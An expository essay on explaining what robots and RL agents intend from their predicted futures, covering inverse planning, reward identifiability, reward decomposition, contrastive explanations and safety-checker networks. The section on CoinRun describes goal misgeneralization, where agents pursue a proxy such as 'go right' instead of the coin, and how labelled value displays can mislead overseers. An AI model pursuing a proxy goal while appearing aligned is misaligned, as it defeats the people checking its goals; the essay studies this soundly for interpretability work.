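A no-smoking sign is a picture with a line through it, and people understand it easily. If pictures can include conventions like this, the second premise looks false. Grzankowski imagines other conventions, such as holding a picture to your forehead to assert what it shows and to your left cheek to deny it, or drawing a "~" in its top left corner. He thinks these miss Crane and Sainsbury's point, because the "~" doesn't depict anything. But a crossed-out frame would be equally useful to an engineer trying to understand a robot whether or not the cross counted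 as part of the picture.

Crossing out resembles verbal negation in one helpful way. Giora and colleagues (2009) point out that people who say "not X" often want their listeners to keep X in mind rather than replace it with an alternative. Crossing out a picture of the handle grip also keeps that grip in view, which showing the rim grip instead would not do.

A world model learns to predict what cameras record, and cameras don't record red crosses over the cup handles an agent has rejected. A model that drew one would be making a prediction error, and training reduces those errors. If a red cross did appear in a predicted frame, it would most likely be an object in the scene, such as tape on the table. Web video contains many arrows, captions and split screens, so models trained on it might generate some. But an arrow would then be part of the footage the model was predicting, just as a lamp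 might be.

Engineers can add the marks themselves. A display for Cosmos Policy could line up the predicted images and cross out all but the one with the highest value estimate. This would be a good way to show what the robot rejected, but the information in the crosses would come from the value estimates and the engineer's rule for drawing them. A caption such as "rejected, value 0.41" would be more informative because it includes the number.

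Another option is to train a model on video with the marks already added, so that it generates crosses and arrows along with the scene. The marks would need the same tests as a written sentence, because a model might learn to draw an arrow at the handle only because its training videos had arrows at handles, regardless of what determined the grip.

Even a reliable mark can be ambiguous. Grzankowski notes that someone who says "This is not how it was" about the coronation painting could mean that none of it happened, that nobody wore red, or that Napoleon crowned himself. A cross over the painting would be at least as ambiguous. A split screen with a different grip on each side could mean "one or the other", "first this, then that" or "this rather than that". An arrow from the handle to the gripper could mean "because of this" or "move here".

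Wittgenstein saw that adding more to the picture doesn't solve this. He imagines someone trying to specify how a drawing of a cube applies by adding a second cube, with lines of projection between the two, and then asks whether people couldn't also apply that diagram in different ways. How people go on to use the diagram settles the matter. So an overlay needs a key, and the key will normally be in words. People may prefer words anyway. *"Looking at" Negation* mentions earlier research in which participants who heard sentences such as "the figure is not blue" preferred to look at the written phrase "no blue" rather than at a blue figure with a cross through it.

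Conventions can therefore overcome the limits of pictures in general, provided that people agree on what the marks mean. The unedited output of a model trained on camera images doesn't contain such marks, so conventions don't help a rendered future of this kind.

### Where pictures do better

A sentence can leave things out without looking incomplete. "Put the cup on the shelf" is a perfectly good plan, and there is no glass in it. In a frame, every visible object has to be somewhere. If a glass stands beside the cup, the rendered future has to show it upright, tipping over or on the floor. A rollout in which the arm sweeps the glass off the table can show this to an observer even though nobody asked about the glass and the instruction didn't mention it. (Whether the robot was trying to break the glass is another matter, as it was with the pilots and the school.)

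A theory by the philosopher John Hyman, also in the Encyclopedia's entry on depiction, helps explain why pictures are so specific. Hyman uses the idea of an object's occlusion shape, the two-dimensional outline it presents from a given point of view. A round coin seen at an angle, for example, has an elliptical occlusion shape. According to Hyman, the patch of a picture that represents an object has exactly the same shape as the object's outline from the picture's point of view. Critics object that this match sometimes fails, and that viewers' experience and the culture in which people make pictures also matter. But camera images follow the optics closely, and a model that learns to predict them should learn much of the same regularity.

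A viewer can often take measurements from a frame. If each pixel covers 2 millimetres of the table, a gap of six pixels between the cup and the glass is about 12 millimetres. A robot could state this distance more exactly in writing, but few written plans for moving a cup would include it.

Distance from the camera is harder to show in a picture. A small glass nearby and a large one further away can have the same outline, and a gripper passing in front of a glass can appear to touch it. A second camera helps a good deal. Westerhoff observes that two pictures of a statue from different positions are sometimes enough to work out how it would look from a position in between.

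A picture doesn't show what is out of sight. Grzankowski discusses an example from Dominic Lopes, another philosopher of pictures, of a man in a hat that covers his whole scalp. The picture can't show whether he is bald, but a sentence can state that he is. Similarly, a gripper closing around a cup may hide the handle, and a camera on a robot's wrist may never show what the robot's elbow is about to hit.

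Having to commit to every visible detail can also mislead. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, argued that an image of a tiger has to show a definite number of stripes, while a description doesn't. Westerhoff disagrees. He treats a picture as something abstract that a painting and a postcard of it can both show, and in that sense the halo in Botticelli's *Annunciation* has no definite size. But he accepts that Botticelli had to paint it at some size. A rendered frame is like the painting, since every pixel needs a colour.

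If a model cannot predict which way a dropped cup will roll, its video may still show the cup rolling to the left, in as much detail as the parts it could predict with confidence. Text can express the uncertainty directly, as in "it may roll either way". Some decoders blur the cup across both positions instead of showing one outcome, because the blur can be a smaller error on average than a sharp cup in the wrong position. Fast movement or a poor decoder could produce the same blur, so a viewer cannot safely read it as "left or right".

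Even Fodor thought that images were useful for some tasks, mainly matching and comparison. In one example Burnston takes from him, a person points to a picture of a man and says "I'm looking for someone taller than this," without having to state a height. An observer can likewise compare a predicted frame with the camera's actual frame without deciding in advance what to measure, and so notice a broken glass they had never thought to ask about.

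Burnston argues that Fodor's own theory makes images redundant, because in it the mind has a language rich enough to describe anything an image could contribute. The same objection applies to robots. In principle, one could write out the position of every object on the table at every step, including the glass. But the robots and cars that write before they move typically produce only a few words about the scene, and may not mention the glass.

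## Which features the agent valued

A robot's rendered future can be accurate in every visible detail without showing which details mattered to the robot. Suppose a robot has to carry a cup from the sink to a table. The short route takes 12 seconds and passes a child standing on a wet patch of floor. The long route takes 20 seconds, over dry floor with no child nearby. If the rendered future shows the robot taking the long route, it doesn't show whether the robot was avoiding the child or the water.

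The robot might have any of these reward functions, among others:

| Reward function | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| minus the time in seconds | −20 | −12 |
| minus the time, and −10 if near the child | −20 | −22 |
| minus the time, and −10 if the floor is wet | −20 | −22 |

The long route gets the higher score with either penalty. The frames and total scores are also the same, so printing the scores on the frames wouldn't show which penalty the robot applied. But the robots have different reasons and, like the two pilots who bomb the same depot, differ in what they would do if the situation changed. If the child had been in another room, a robot that penalises nearness to children would have taken the short route, while one that penalises wet floors would still have taken the long one.

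Another robot might subtract 5 for the child and 5 for the water. Any two penalties that add up to 10 give the same scores, and any two that add up to more than 8 make the long route better.

### What the detour does reveal

The detour shown in the frames suggests that the robot valued something besides time, since a robot that cared only about time would have had little reason to take eight extra seconds.

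Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum turned this kind of inference into a calculation in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Inverse planning models how an agent with a given goal would choose, then works backwards from the choice to the goal. The model assumes that agents usually, but not always, pick the better option. For the cup, one could make the probability of each route proportional to exp(score/4), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The 4 sets how random the robot's choices are, and a larger number would make them more random.

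If only time counts, the long route gets exp(−5), or 0.0067, and the short route gets exp(−3), or 0.0498. The robot then takes the long route with probability 0.0067/(0.0067 + 0.0498), which is 0.12. With either penalty, the short route gets only exp(−5.5), or 0.0041, and the probability of the long route rises to 0.62. The robot is therefore about five times as likely to take the long route with one of the penalties as it is when only time counts.

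Bayes' rule turns this into a judgement about the robot:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is how likely the observer thought each goal was beforehand. An observer who thought the three reward functions equally likely would, after seeing the detour, give 0.09 to time alone and 0.46 to each of the others. That observer would be fairly sure that something besides time matters, but no closer to knowing whether it is the child or the water. Someone who began by thinking the child four times as likely as the water, because engineers worry more about children, would still think so afterwards, based on what they know about engineers and not on the frames.

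The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the assumed noise. If the noise were 1 instead of 4, the detour would be about 2,600 times more likely under a penalty than under time alone. If it were 20, the detour would be only 1.3 times more likely. An observer with a single rendered future usually cannot check which noise level is right.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through simple mazes, told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places, and asked how likely each place was to be its goal. While the path was equally good for reaching two of the places, A and B, people rated them about equally likely. Some mazes had a wall with a gap that offered a shortcut to B. If the dot went around the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest moves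 fitted both. So passing up a shortcut to a goal can be evidence that the agent isn't heading there, provided the observer can see the shortcut.

The best model, which allowed the alien to change its mind occasionally, correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings. A crude rule based only on the latest move reached 0.96 but failed in the cases with the gap. These figures measure agreement with people, not accuracy about an agent. The participants also had a list of possible goals, while someone watching a robot has to come up with their own list. If the short route also had a low lamp that the robot was avoiding, and the observer hadn't thought of lamps, the calculation would divide the probability among the wrong answers.

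### How far behaviour narrows down the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general problem of finding the reward function behind an agent's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), an early paper on the subject, describes a difficulty called degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, because it makes all behaviour equally good and so fits any robot. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives as sharply as possible. This rules out zero, but it doesn't show whether the penalty is for the child or the water, because both penalties separate the two routes equally.

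Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much different kinds of evidence leave open, even with unlimited data. Some of what remains open is harmless. One can replace a reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the present state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. Φ can attach any number to each state, as long as it is zero where the task ends. Suppose Φ is 5 in a doorway and zero elsewhere, and γ is 0.99. The robot gains 4.95 when it steps into the doorway and loses 5 when it steps out. Because the loss comes a step later, discounting shrinks it to 4.95, and the two cancel. The robot's best choices are the same with or without the doorway bonus, in any environment. The doorway is therefore not a reason for anything the robot does,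 and an observer who can't detect the bonus has missed nothing.

The case of the child and the water is more serious. In this room, the robot can't get close to the child without crossing the wet patch, or cross the wet patch without getting close to the child. A penalty for one and a penalty for the other therefore give different rewards only in situations that can't arise here, such as passing a child on a dry floor. Skalse and colleagues prove that even knowing the exact total reward for every course of events possible from the start doesn't constrain the reward for unreachable situations at all. But the floor may be dry tomorrow, and then it will matter a great deal which penalty the robot has.

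A robot that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. A perfect robot would take the long route whenever the penalties totaled more than 8, so an observer couldn't tell a total of 10 from a total of 20. The erratic robot takes the long route 62% of the time when the total is 10 and 95% of the time when it is 20. Someone who watched it make the trip many times, and knew how erratic it was, could work out the total but not how much of it was for the child.

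Even an agent's own value estimates don't fully determine its reward function. They fix only the average reward over the possible results of each action. If a nudge sends a cup left or right with equal probability, a reward of 2 for left and 0 for right gives the nudge the same value as a reward of 1 for either. On a sloping table, where the cup nearly always rolled left, the two would give very different values. Skalse and colleagues show that this problem can be severe: if the effects of actions differ in enough situations between one environment and another, a reward function learned in the first may be essentially unconstrained in the second. (The result depends on letting rewards vary with what an action leads to, as they do for the nudge.)

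An observer can use different environments to distinguish reward functions that look the same in one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show, for a class of agents whose choices include some randomness, that observing the same reward function in sufficiently different environments helps to identify it, as does observing it with two different discount factors. In the cup example, drying the floor, leaving the child there and letting the robot choose again would be enough. A robot that penalises nearness to the child would still take the long route with probability 0.62, while one that penalises water would take it with probability 0.12. Three detours in a row would therefore be about 140 times as likely from the first robot as from the second. A rendered future of each new choice would serve as well as the trip itself, if the robot reliably does what it renders.

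### What a value leaves out

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that reading an agent's value estimates doesn't remove the guesswork, because the values of a conventionally trained agent don't in general determine what future it expects. This is the converse of the problem that behaviour doesn't determine the reward.

Their paper is about Q-values, which estimate the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. The proof uses a small example in which an agent first goes up or down, for no reward. On its second move, it can collect 2 by going the same way again or 1 by switching direction. Both first moves are therefore worth 2, and so is the starting position. Since the two best routes end in different places but have the same value, nobody can work out from that value which route the agent expects to follow.

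Yau and colleagues state their theorem as if such an explanation could never be recovered when there is more than one best policy. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), a reviewer objected that one counterexample shows only that recovery isn't always possible. The reviewer seems right, because an engineer with the agent's values for every position and an accurate map of what each move does could follow the highest values step by step and see where they led.

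The reviewer also asked what the method offers beyond running the agent forward in this way. The paper's blackjack example gives the best answer. Yau and colleagues trained one agent on a small, fixed collection of past games. The agent overestimated its chances of going over 21 if it took another card, so it stopped too early. A simulation would show how the cards really tend to fall, but not the losses that explain the agent's caution by having lowered its value for taking a card.

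To capture them, the method keeps a second record during training, called a belief map. After each move, ordinary Q-learning adjusts a value towards the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, a*:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. The belief map H goes through the same adjustment:

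H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

H(s, a) is a list of numbers with an entry for every combination of state and action, and 1(s, a) is a list with a 1 for the present combination and zeros elsewhere. With training, each entry in H(s, a) comes to hold the number of times the agent should expect to be in that situation, with later visits counting for less. In the tiny example, going up and going down have equal values, but the map for going up would have a 1 beside the upper move that gives a reward of 2, while the map for going down would have a 1 beside the lower one.

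For agents that store their values in a table, multiplying every entry in a map by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly the Q-value. If the values and the maps all start at zero, they match, and every adjustment preserves the match. Deep networks start from random numbers, so the first step of this proof fails, and Yau and colleagues offer only an approximation for them.

The paper calls the contents of a belief map intended outcomes, which overstates what the map shows. The map for the long route would contain a dry floor and no child, but it wouldn't show which of them the robot was after. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) has a stricter test, under which an agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that some other action also produced that outcome would make the other action just as good as the one it took. For instance, a robot surgeon whose patient dies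 in an operation did not intend the death, since refusing to operate would be no better if it were certain to kill the patient too.

In the cup example, the test requires that the short route also be guaranteed to avoid the child, perhaps because a parent has led the child away. If the robot is penalized for being near children, the short route's score rises from −22 to −12, which beats the long route. If the penalty is for water, the score stays at −22. So only a robot with the first penalty took the long route in order to avoid the child. But running the test on paper requires knowing the reward function, which the observer was trying to find out.

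### The coin at the end of the level

Engineers can be wrong about what their agent is pursuing, even when they wrote its reward function. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows this in experiments with agents trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall.

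The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned something like "go right", which had earned the full reward throughout training. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Further experiments suggested that the agent was moving right rather than heading for the wall.

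These agents chose their moves directly from the screen and had no world model, so they rendered no futures. If one had rendered them, its predictions in the training levels would have shown the character reaching the coin and the right-hand end at the same moment. A viewer would naturally have thought the agent wanted the coin, especially if they had read the reward function.

Another of their experiments separated colour from shape. The researchers trained an agent in mazes to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The training reward did not determine which of the two it should prefer.

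Success rates can also hide the problem, because a character running to the right will sometimes bump into the coin. In a later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), a conventionally trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels after it had been moved, while an agent used as a baseline for ignoring the coin got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

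More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods on similar games. It reports separately on "distinguishing" levels, where pursuing the true goal and pursuing its stand-in lead to different behavior, and "non-distinguishing" levels, where they lead to the same behavior. In two of its three games, every method did well on the non-distinguishing levels, whatever the mix of levels in training, so good results there were no evidence that an agent had learned the right goal. A rendered future from a non-distinguishing level has the same weakness,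 even if the picture is sharp.

### Breaking the score into parts

A single total can hide whether a robot was avoiding a child or a puddle, so an obvious remedy is to show the parts of the total. Yau and colleagues describe a method by Juozapaitis and colleagues, called reward decomposition, in which an agent learns a separate value for each named component of its reward. For the short route, a robot that avoids children would display −12 for time, −10 for the child and 0 for the floor. A robot that avoids water would display −12 for time, 0 for the child and −10 for the floor. Both totals are −22, but an observer can now see which penalty made the difference.

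One can also split the reward by when it arrives. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up has a value of 3.26 and flying down 3.52. These values are close, but the rewards arrive at different times. The drone's predicted discounted rewards over five steps are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 if it flies up, and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 if it flies down. Adding up either list gives the ordinary value, but one can't recover the list from the value alone.

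Towers therefore modified and retrained existing Atari agents to predict each of the next 40 rewards separately, plus one figure for all later rewards. The retrained agents scored about as well as the originals. In the bat-and-ball game Breakout, they predicted a reward about every 15 steps, which fits the time between broken bricks.

The timing of a predicted penalty can sometimes identify a feature even if no one has named it. Suppose the robot would reach the water after 4 seconds and the child, who is standing further along the short route, after 9. A penalty at 4 seconds would point to the water, and one at 9 seconds to the child. If the child is standing in the water, though, a penalty for either would fall at the same moment, so its timing wouldn't show which one it was for.

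Towers tested whether such displays help people identify an agent's goal. He trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life. He showed 100 people screens from the game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and asked them to pick its goal from the four. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. People chose correctly 34.9% of the time with a language model's written summary of the predicted rewards, and 28.7% of the time with a description of the agent's next action.

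Videos of what the agent had done in similar situations did best, at 53.0%. This is good evidence that video can help people recognise a goal, although the clips were recordings of past play, not predictions. Even so, people who saw the agent that was after dots chose pills and ghosts slightly more often than dots. An agent hunting for pills eats many dots on the way, so this confusion is much like the one with the coin. The written summaries worked well only for the agent that was trying to lose a life, which people identified about half the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, and Towers thinks most participants lacked the technical knowledge to interpret differences in the size and timing of positive ones. A summary that named the component, such as "expects to eat a ghost", would presumably have been easier to use.

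Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice, scored lowest, at 22.5%. Towers suggests that they mislead people when those parts aren't the ones a person would associate with the goal.

Named components carry a similar risk. A designer chooses the name "coin" and writes the rule that gives 10 points for touching one, but the network learns to predict those points from whatever on the screen goes with them. Langosco and colleagues found that two parts of an agent trained on CoinRun had learned different stand-ins for the coin. The critic, which estimates value, had learned to go by location, while the part that picks the moves had learned to go right. If such a critic had displayed its predictions under the heading "coin", the figure could have gone up as the character approached the place where coins used to be, even with the real coin far behind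 it.

The cup-carrying robot could have the same problem. If children in its training scenes nearly always stood near the sink, where the floor was often wet, the component called "near child" might respond mainly to puddles. The display would then wrongly attribute a detour around the water to the child. An engineer could test for this by drying the floor, leaving the child in place, and checking whether the component changes and whether the robot still takes the detour.

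## Which alternatives the agent rejected

Someone who asks why the robot took the long route usually has another route in mind. The philosopher Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that many why-questions mean "Why this rather than that?", and that changing the "that" can change the answer. In one of his examples, a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It doesn't explain why the famine happened in India rather than in other countries that had the same drought, but the government's failure to store enough food might.

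In the question "Why this rather than that?", philosophers call the "that" a foil. A contrastive reason is what made an agent choose one option rather than a particular foil. To find one, Lipton suggests looking for a cause that has no counterpart on the foil's side. For example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this choice only if Oxford hadn't invited him too. His wish to be among friends helped cause the trip, but it doesn't explain why he chose Monash, because he had friends in both places. Similarly, the instruction to bring the cup to the table explains why the robot moved, but not why it took one route rather than another. A single rendered future shows only one side of the contrast. Viewers have to supply the other side, and they may think of an option the robot never had.

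Foils also make the question easier to answer. Instead of taking the long route, the robot might have taken the short one, waited for the child to leave or put the cup down, and each alternative needs a different explanation. Naming one makes clear which comparison the person is asking about.

People do seem to ask contrastive questions about automated plans. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected 168 questions from 15 people about plans in three scenarios, and classed 89.9% of them as contrastive. In the largest group, 75 questions, people asked why a plan included an action rather than leaving it out. Almost any "why did it do that?" fits this category, so the 35 questions about why the plan used one action rather than another are better evidence.

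### A third route

Suppose the cup-carrying robot can also reach the table by a third route, which takes 15 seconds and has a dry floor but passes close to the child. The scores are now:

| Reward function | Long route | Short route | Third route |
|---|---|---|---|
| minus the time in seconds | −20 | −12 | −15 |
| minus the time, and −10 if near the child | −20 | −22 | −25 |
| minus the time, and −10 if the floor is wet | −20 | −22 | −15 |

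The robot that avoids children still takes the long route, while the one that avoids wet floors switches to the third. The choice among all three routes therefore distinguishes two reasons that the choice between the original two could not.

The third route also sets a lower limit on the penalty for the child. It is 5 seconds quicker than the long route, so a robot that always picks the highest score will reject it only if that penalty is more than 5. Suppose the penalties are 6 for the child and 4 for the water. The long route then scores highest, at −20, compared with −21 for the third route and −22 for the short one. The robot chose the long route over the third because of the child. It chose the long route over the short one because of the child and the water together, as neither penalty alone would have outweighed the 8 seconds saved. The action therefore has two contrastive reasons,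 and a film of the robot taking the long route would not show either of them.

All this assumes that the robot considered the third route. With the same noisy choice rule as before, a robot that compares all three routes takes the long one with probability 0.53 if it avoids children and 0.20 if it avoids water, so one detour is 2.7 times as likely from the robot that avoids children. If neither robot considered the third route, both probabilities are 0.62 and the detour is no evidence for either explanation. An observer who thinks there is an even chance that the robot considered it should use the averages, 0.58 and 0.41, which make the detour only 1.4 times as likely from the robot that avoids children. The third route may be visible in the rendered frames, for instance as an open doorway, even if the robot never evaluated a path through it.

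An engineer can add a missing foil afterwards. Krarup and colleagues' system turns a person's question into a constraint, such as "use the third route", and solves the planning problem again so the person can compare the two plans. For the robot that avoids children, this would produce a plan that scores −25. That result would show that the third route was worse by the robot's own standard, but not that the robot had ever rejected it.

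### Agents that compare and agents that copy

Some robots act without rejecting any alternatives. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, distinguishes two uses of a predicted future. A planner specifies several actions, predicts the result of each and picks the action with the best predicted result. A world-action model trained only to imitate demonstrations generates a future like those in the demonstrations, then works out the action that goes with it.

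Yu proves that, with ideal training, the second kind of system satisfies

π(a | h) = ∫ p(y | h) p(a | h, y) dy = p(a | h)

Here h is everything the robot has observed so far, y is a future, a is an action, and each p is a probability in the demonstrations. The integral has the same form as the imagine-then-execute formula and equals how often the human demonstrators took each action. If they took the long route in 62 of 100 demonstrations from the same starting point, the trained robot will take it 62% of the time, and so will a robot that copies actions without predicting anything.

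If someone sees this robot's rendered detour and asks why it didn't take the short route, the most accurate answer may be that the random draw came out that way. In 38 of 100 runs from the same start, with the child and the water in the same places, it would have rendered and taken the short route.

The robot can still have reasons in the sense used here. If it takes the long route 62% of the time when the child is there and 12% when the child isn't, the child's presence makes the detour much more likely. An engineer could discover this by moving the child. But the robot never scored the short route and found it worse. The operators may have done so, and the robot learned from their choices.

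The robot can also copy the operators' choices without learning their reasons. Yu gives an abstract example in which the demonstrator sees something that the learner doesn't. Suppose that a child is near the short route half the time, out of the camera's view, and the operators take the long route whenever they see the child. From the camera images alone, the robot learns to take the long route half the time. Its rendered detours look like the operators', but they don't depend on whether the child is there.

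These results assume perfect training and a robot that draws its futures with the probabilities it has learned. They don't cover a robot that always uses the most likely future, or one that generates several and lets a separate program choose. Yu also shows that the same model can be used to imitate or to plan. In the earlier cup example, the overall probability of a wrist turn was 0.66, of which 0.63 came from videos of the handle grip. So if the wrist turns, the gripper takes the handle with probability 0.63/0.66, or 0.95. If the wrist stays straight, that probability is 0.07/0.34, or 0.21. An engineer could score each grip and have the robot use these forecasts to pick the better movement, which would turn the imitator into a planner without retraining it.

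Those forecasts are reliable only if nothing outside the recordings influenced both the demonstrators' actions and the results. For an action the demonstrators never took, the calculation divides by zero. If the recordings only show people going one way, the model may therefore have no answer to what would have happened if the agent had gone the other way.

### Lists of candidates

A planner, by contrast, can supply a record of options it actually evaluated and rejected, such as Cosmos Policy's predicted images with their value estimates.

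The list may not contain the options a person would ask about, though. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates about 8,000 candidates before each movement. Many differ only slightly in how the arm moves, and none is labeled "take the handle". The best rejected candidate is likely to be almost the same as the chosen one, so films of the two would look alike. Someone would have to sort the candidates into meaningful groups, and the choice of groups would partly determine what the display seemed to show.

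Other systems reject actions without comparing them. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose policy proposes a block of 16 commands. Its video network predicts what the cameras would see if the robot carried out those commands, and a small separate network called Safe-Guard gives the proposal a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a set threshold, the robot carries out the commands. Otherwise it backs away, observes the scene again and makes a new proposal. An engineer could save the predicted images of every rejected proposal, but if the robot rejected one proposal and accepted the next, the only reason would be that the first failed the check and the second passed. The robot doesn't rank the two, so it might have rejected a quick movement and accepted a clumsy one.

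In 400 simulated trials, the check cut the share with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8%. The share was 14.8% when Safe-Guard was given the policy's default predicted future instead of one based on the proposed commands, and 16.8% when it was given no predicted future. For this check, a picture of what the proposed commands would do is therefore more useful than a general forecast.

### What a score leaves out

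A score ranks futures without showing which difference between them decided the ranking. Safe-Guard learned from several kinds of hazard, including collisions, dropped objects and a knife moving towards a person's hand, but it sorts proposals only into safe and risky. It also scores each of the 16 commands, so an engineer can see roughly when a hazard would occur, but a high score at the eleventh command could mean either that the cup would slip or that the arm would hit the glass.

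The predicted images might suggest what raised a proposal's score, but the network also receives the commands directly as input. Accuracy fell by 36.8 percentage points when Shan and colleagues swapped in the commands of a different proposal, and by 10.9 points when they swapped the predicted images. So if a predicted image shows a cup slipping, the slip may not be what raised the score.

Value estimates are ambiguous in a similar way. With the discount factor used earlier, a value of 0.41 could mean an even chance of success in 20 steps or certain success in about 89 steps. The value alone therefore doesn't show whether the robot rejected an option because it was too risky or because it was too slow.

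Scores for several rejected options, however, can sometimes show why the agent rejected one of them when that option's score alone cannot. Suppose a display gives −20, −22 and −25 for the long, short and third routes, and the observer knows that each second lowers the score by 1. The short route takes 12 seconds, so its other penalties must add up to 10. The third takes 15 seconds, so its other penalties also add up to 10. There is no water on the third route, so the child must account for all 10, and the wet floor on the short route adds no penalty.

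But this depends on the example having only two features that matter and adding their penalties together. Real routes also differ in lighting, number of turns and distance from the furniture. Each extra feature that might have counted requires another candidate in which it varies separately from the rest. A planner generates candidates to find a good action, so it may not produce the ones needed.

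### Showing people both outcomes

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested whether people understand an agent better when they can see what it didn't do. Their method, COViz, uses a simulated motorway where the agent drives a green car. At a chosen moment, the software forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it drive as usual for seven more steps. The viewer sees the real outcome and the alternative in one video, with a red rectangle that starts around the green car and moves away as the two paths diverge.

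The researchers trained three agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. For each agent, participants watched four scenes and judged which of two rewards it prioritized. The software picked scenes in which the two paths ended in states with very different values.

In the first study, with 115 people after exclusions, each person saw one type of explanation. Those who saw only videos of the agent's behaviour got 31% of the comparisons right. The figure was 42% with COViz, 45% with bars showing the reward decomposition of the chosen action, and 64% with both. In a second study, 49 people tried all three types of explanation, and the results were similar, at 40% for COViz, 48% for the bars and 63% for both. These people always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but it can't explain the result of the first study, where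 each person saw only one type.

Seeing the rejected outcome therefore helped, but people were still wrong more than half the time. Amitai and colleagues describe each method on its own as better than random guessing, which is hard to reconcile with a choice between two rewards, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also acknowledge that COViz doesn't explicitly answer the question "why". Combining the methods helped most with an agent whose two strongest preferences were for changing lanes and for the right-hand lane. A car has to change lanes to reach the right-hand one, so these preferences are hard to tell apart from video alone, as with the child and the water.

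People shown bars without video saw them only for the chosen action, while people shown bars with video saw them for both actions. No group saw both sets of bars without the video, so some of the gain may have come from comparing the numbers rather than from the video.

The alternative video is also something the researchers made for viewers. The agent's network gives a value to each of five actions, such as speeding up or moving left, but never generates the seven steps that follow. The agent ranked the rejected action second but didn't predict the scene in the video. Since the software forces only one action, an agent can often steer straight back to its original path, making the two videos nearly identical.

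Participants liked the video more than their results justified. In the second study, 28 of the 49 ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last, although participants did best with it.

### Chosen and rejected lines in chess

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, leaves a much fuller record of what it rejected. Before each move, it builds a tree of possible continuations and records each one's estimated value and how often the search visited it. The visit counts show roughly how much it searched each option, which a list of candidates would not.

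Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used these trees to look for ideas behind the program's moves. They point out that the mathematical reason for a choice is simple, since the chosen line has the higher estimated value at each move, but that many conceptual explanations may fit. The line might increase something useful, such as the activity of the pieces, or avoid something bad, such as losing a piece. The choice might also be arbitrary because the chosen and rejected lines are about equally good, so the researchers left out pairs with similar values and visit counts.

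For the remaining pairs, they compared the network's internal numbers along the chosen line with those along an inferior one. They looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the lists of internal numbers after t moves of the chosen and the inferior line, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If v stands for a concept, the chosen line contains at least as much of it throughout. For a concept the program avoids, the inequality reverses. Many lists v could satisfy the inequality, so the method favors those with few non-zero entries and adds further inferior lines that branch off later in the game.

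Passing the test doesn't prove that the concept was AlphaZero's reason, because other concepts could pass too. For example, "less water" and "further from the child" would both separate the long route from the short one. The researchers therefore kept only concepts that helped teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose the same moves in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed concepts that human games captured just as well.

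Comparing two lines can reveal a lot when they differ in only one respect. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The two lines reach the same position, except that in AlphaZero's the black pawn has advanced one square. That advance exposes the black king and makes a later queen sacrifice work, whereas White would be losing with the pawn still at home. Without the grandmaster's line for comparison, AlphaZero's line looks like a waste of time.

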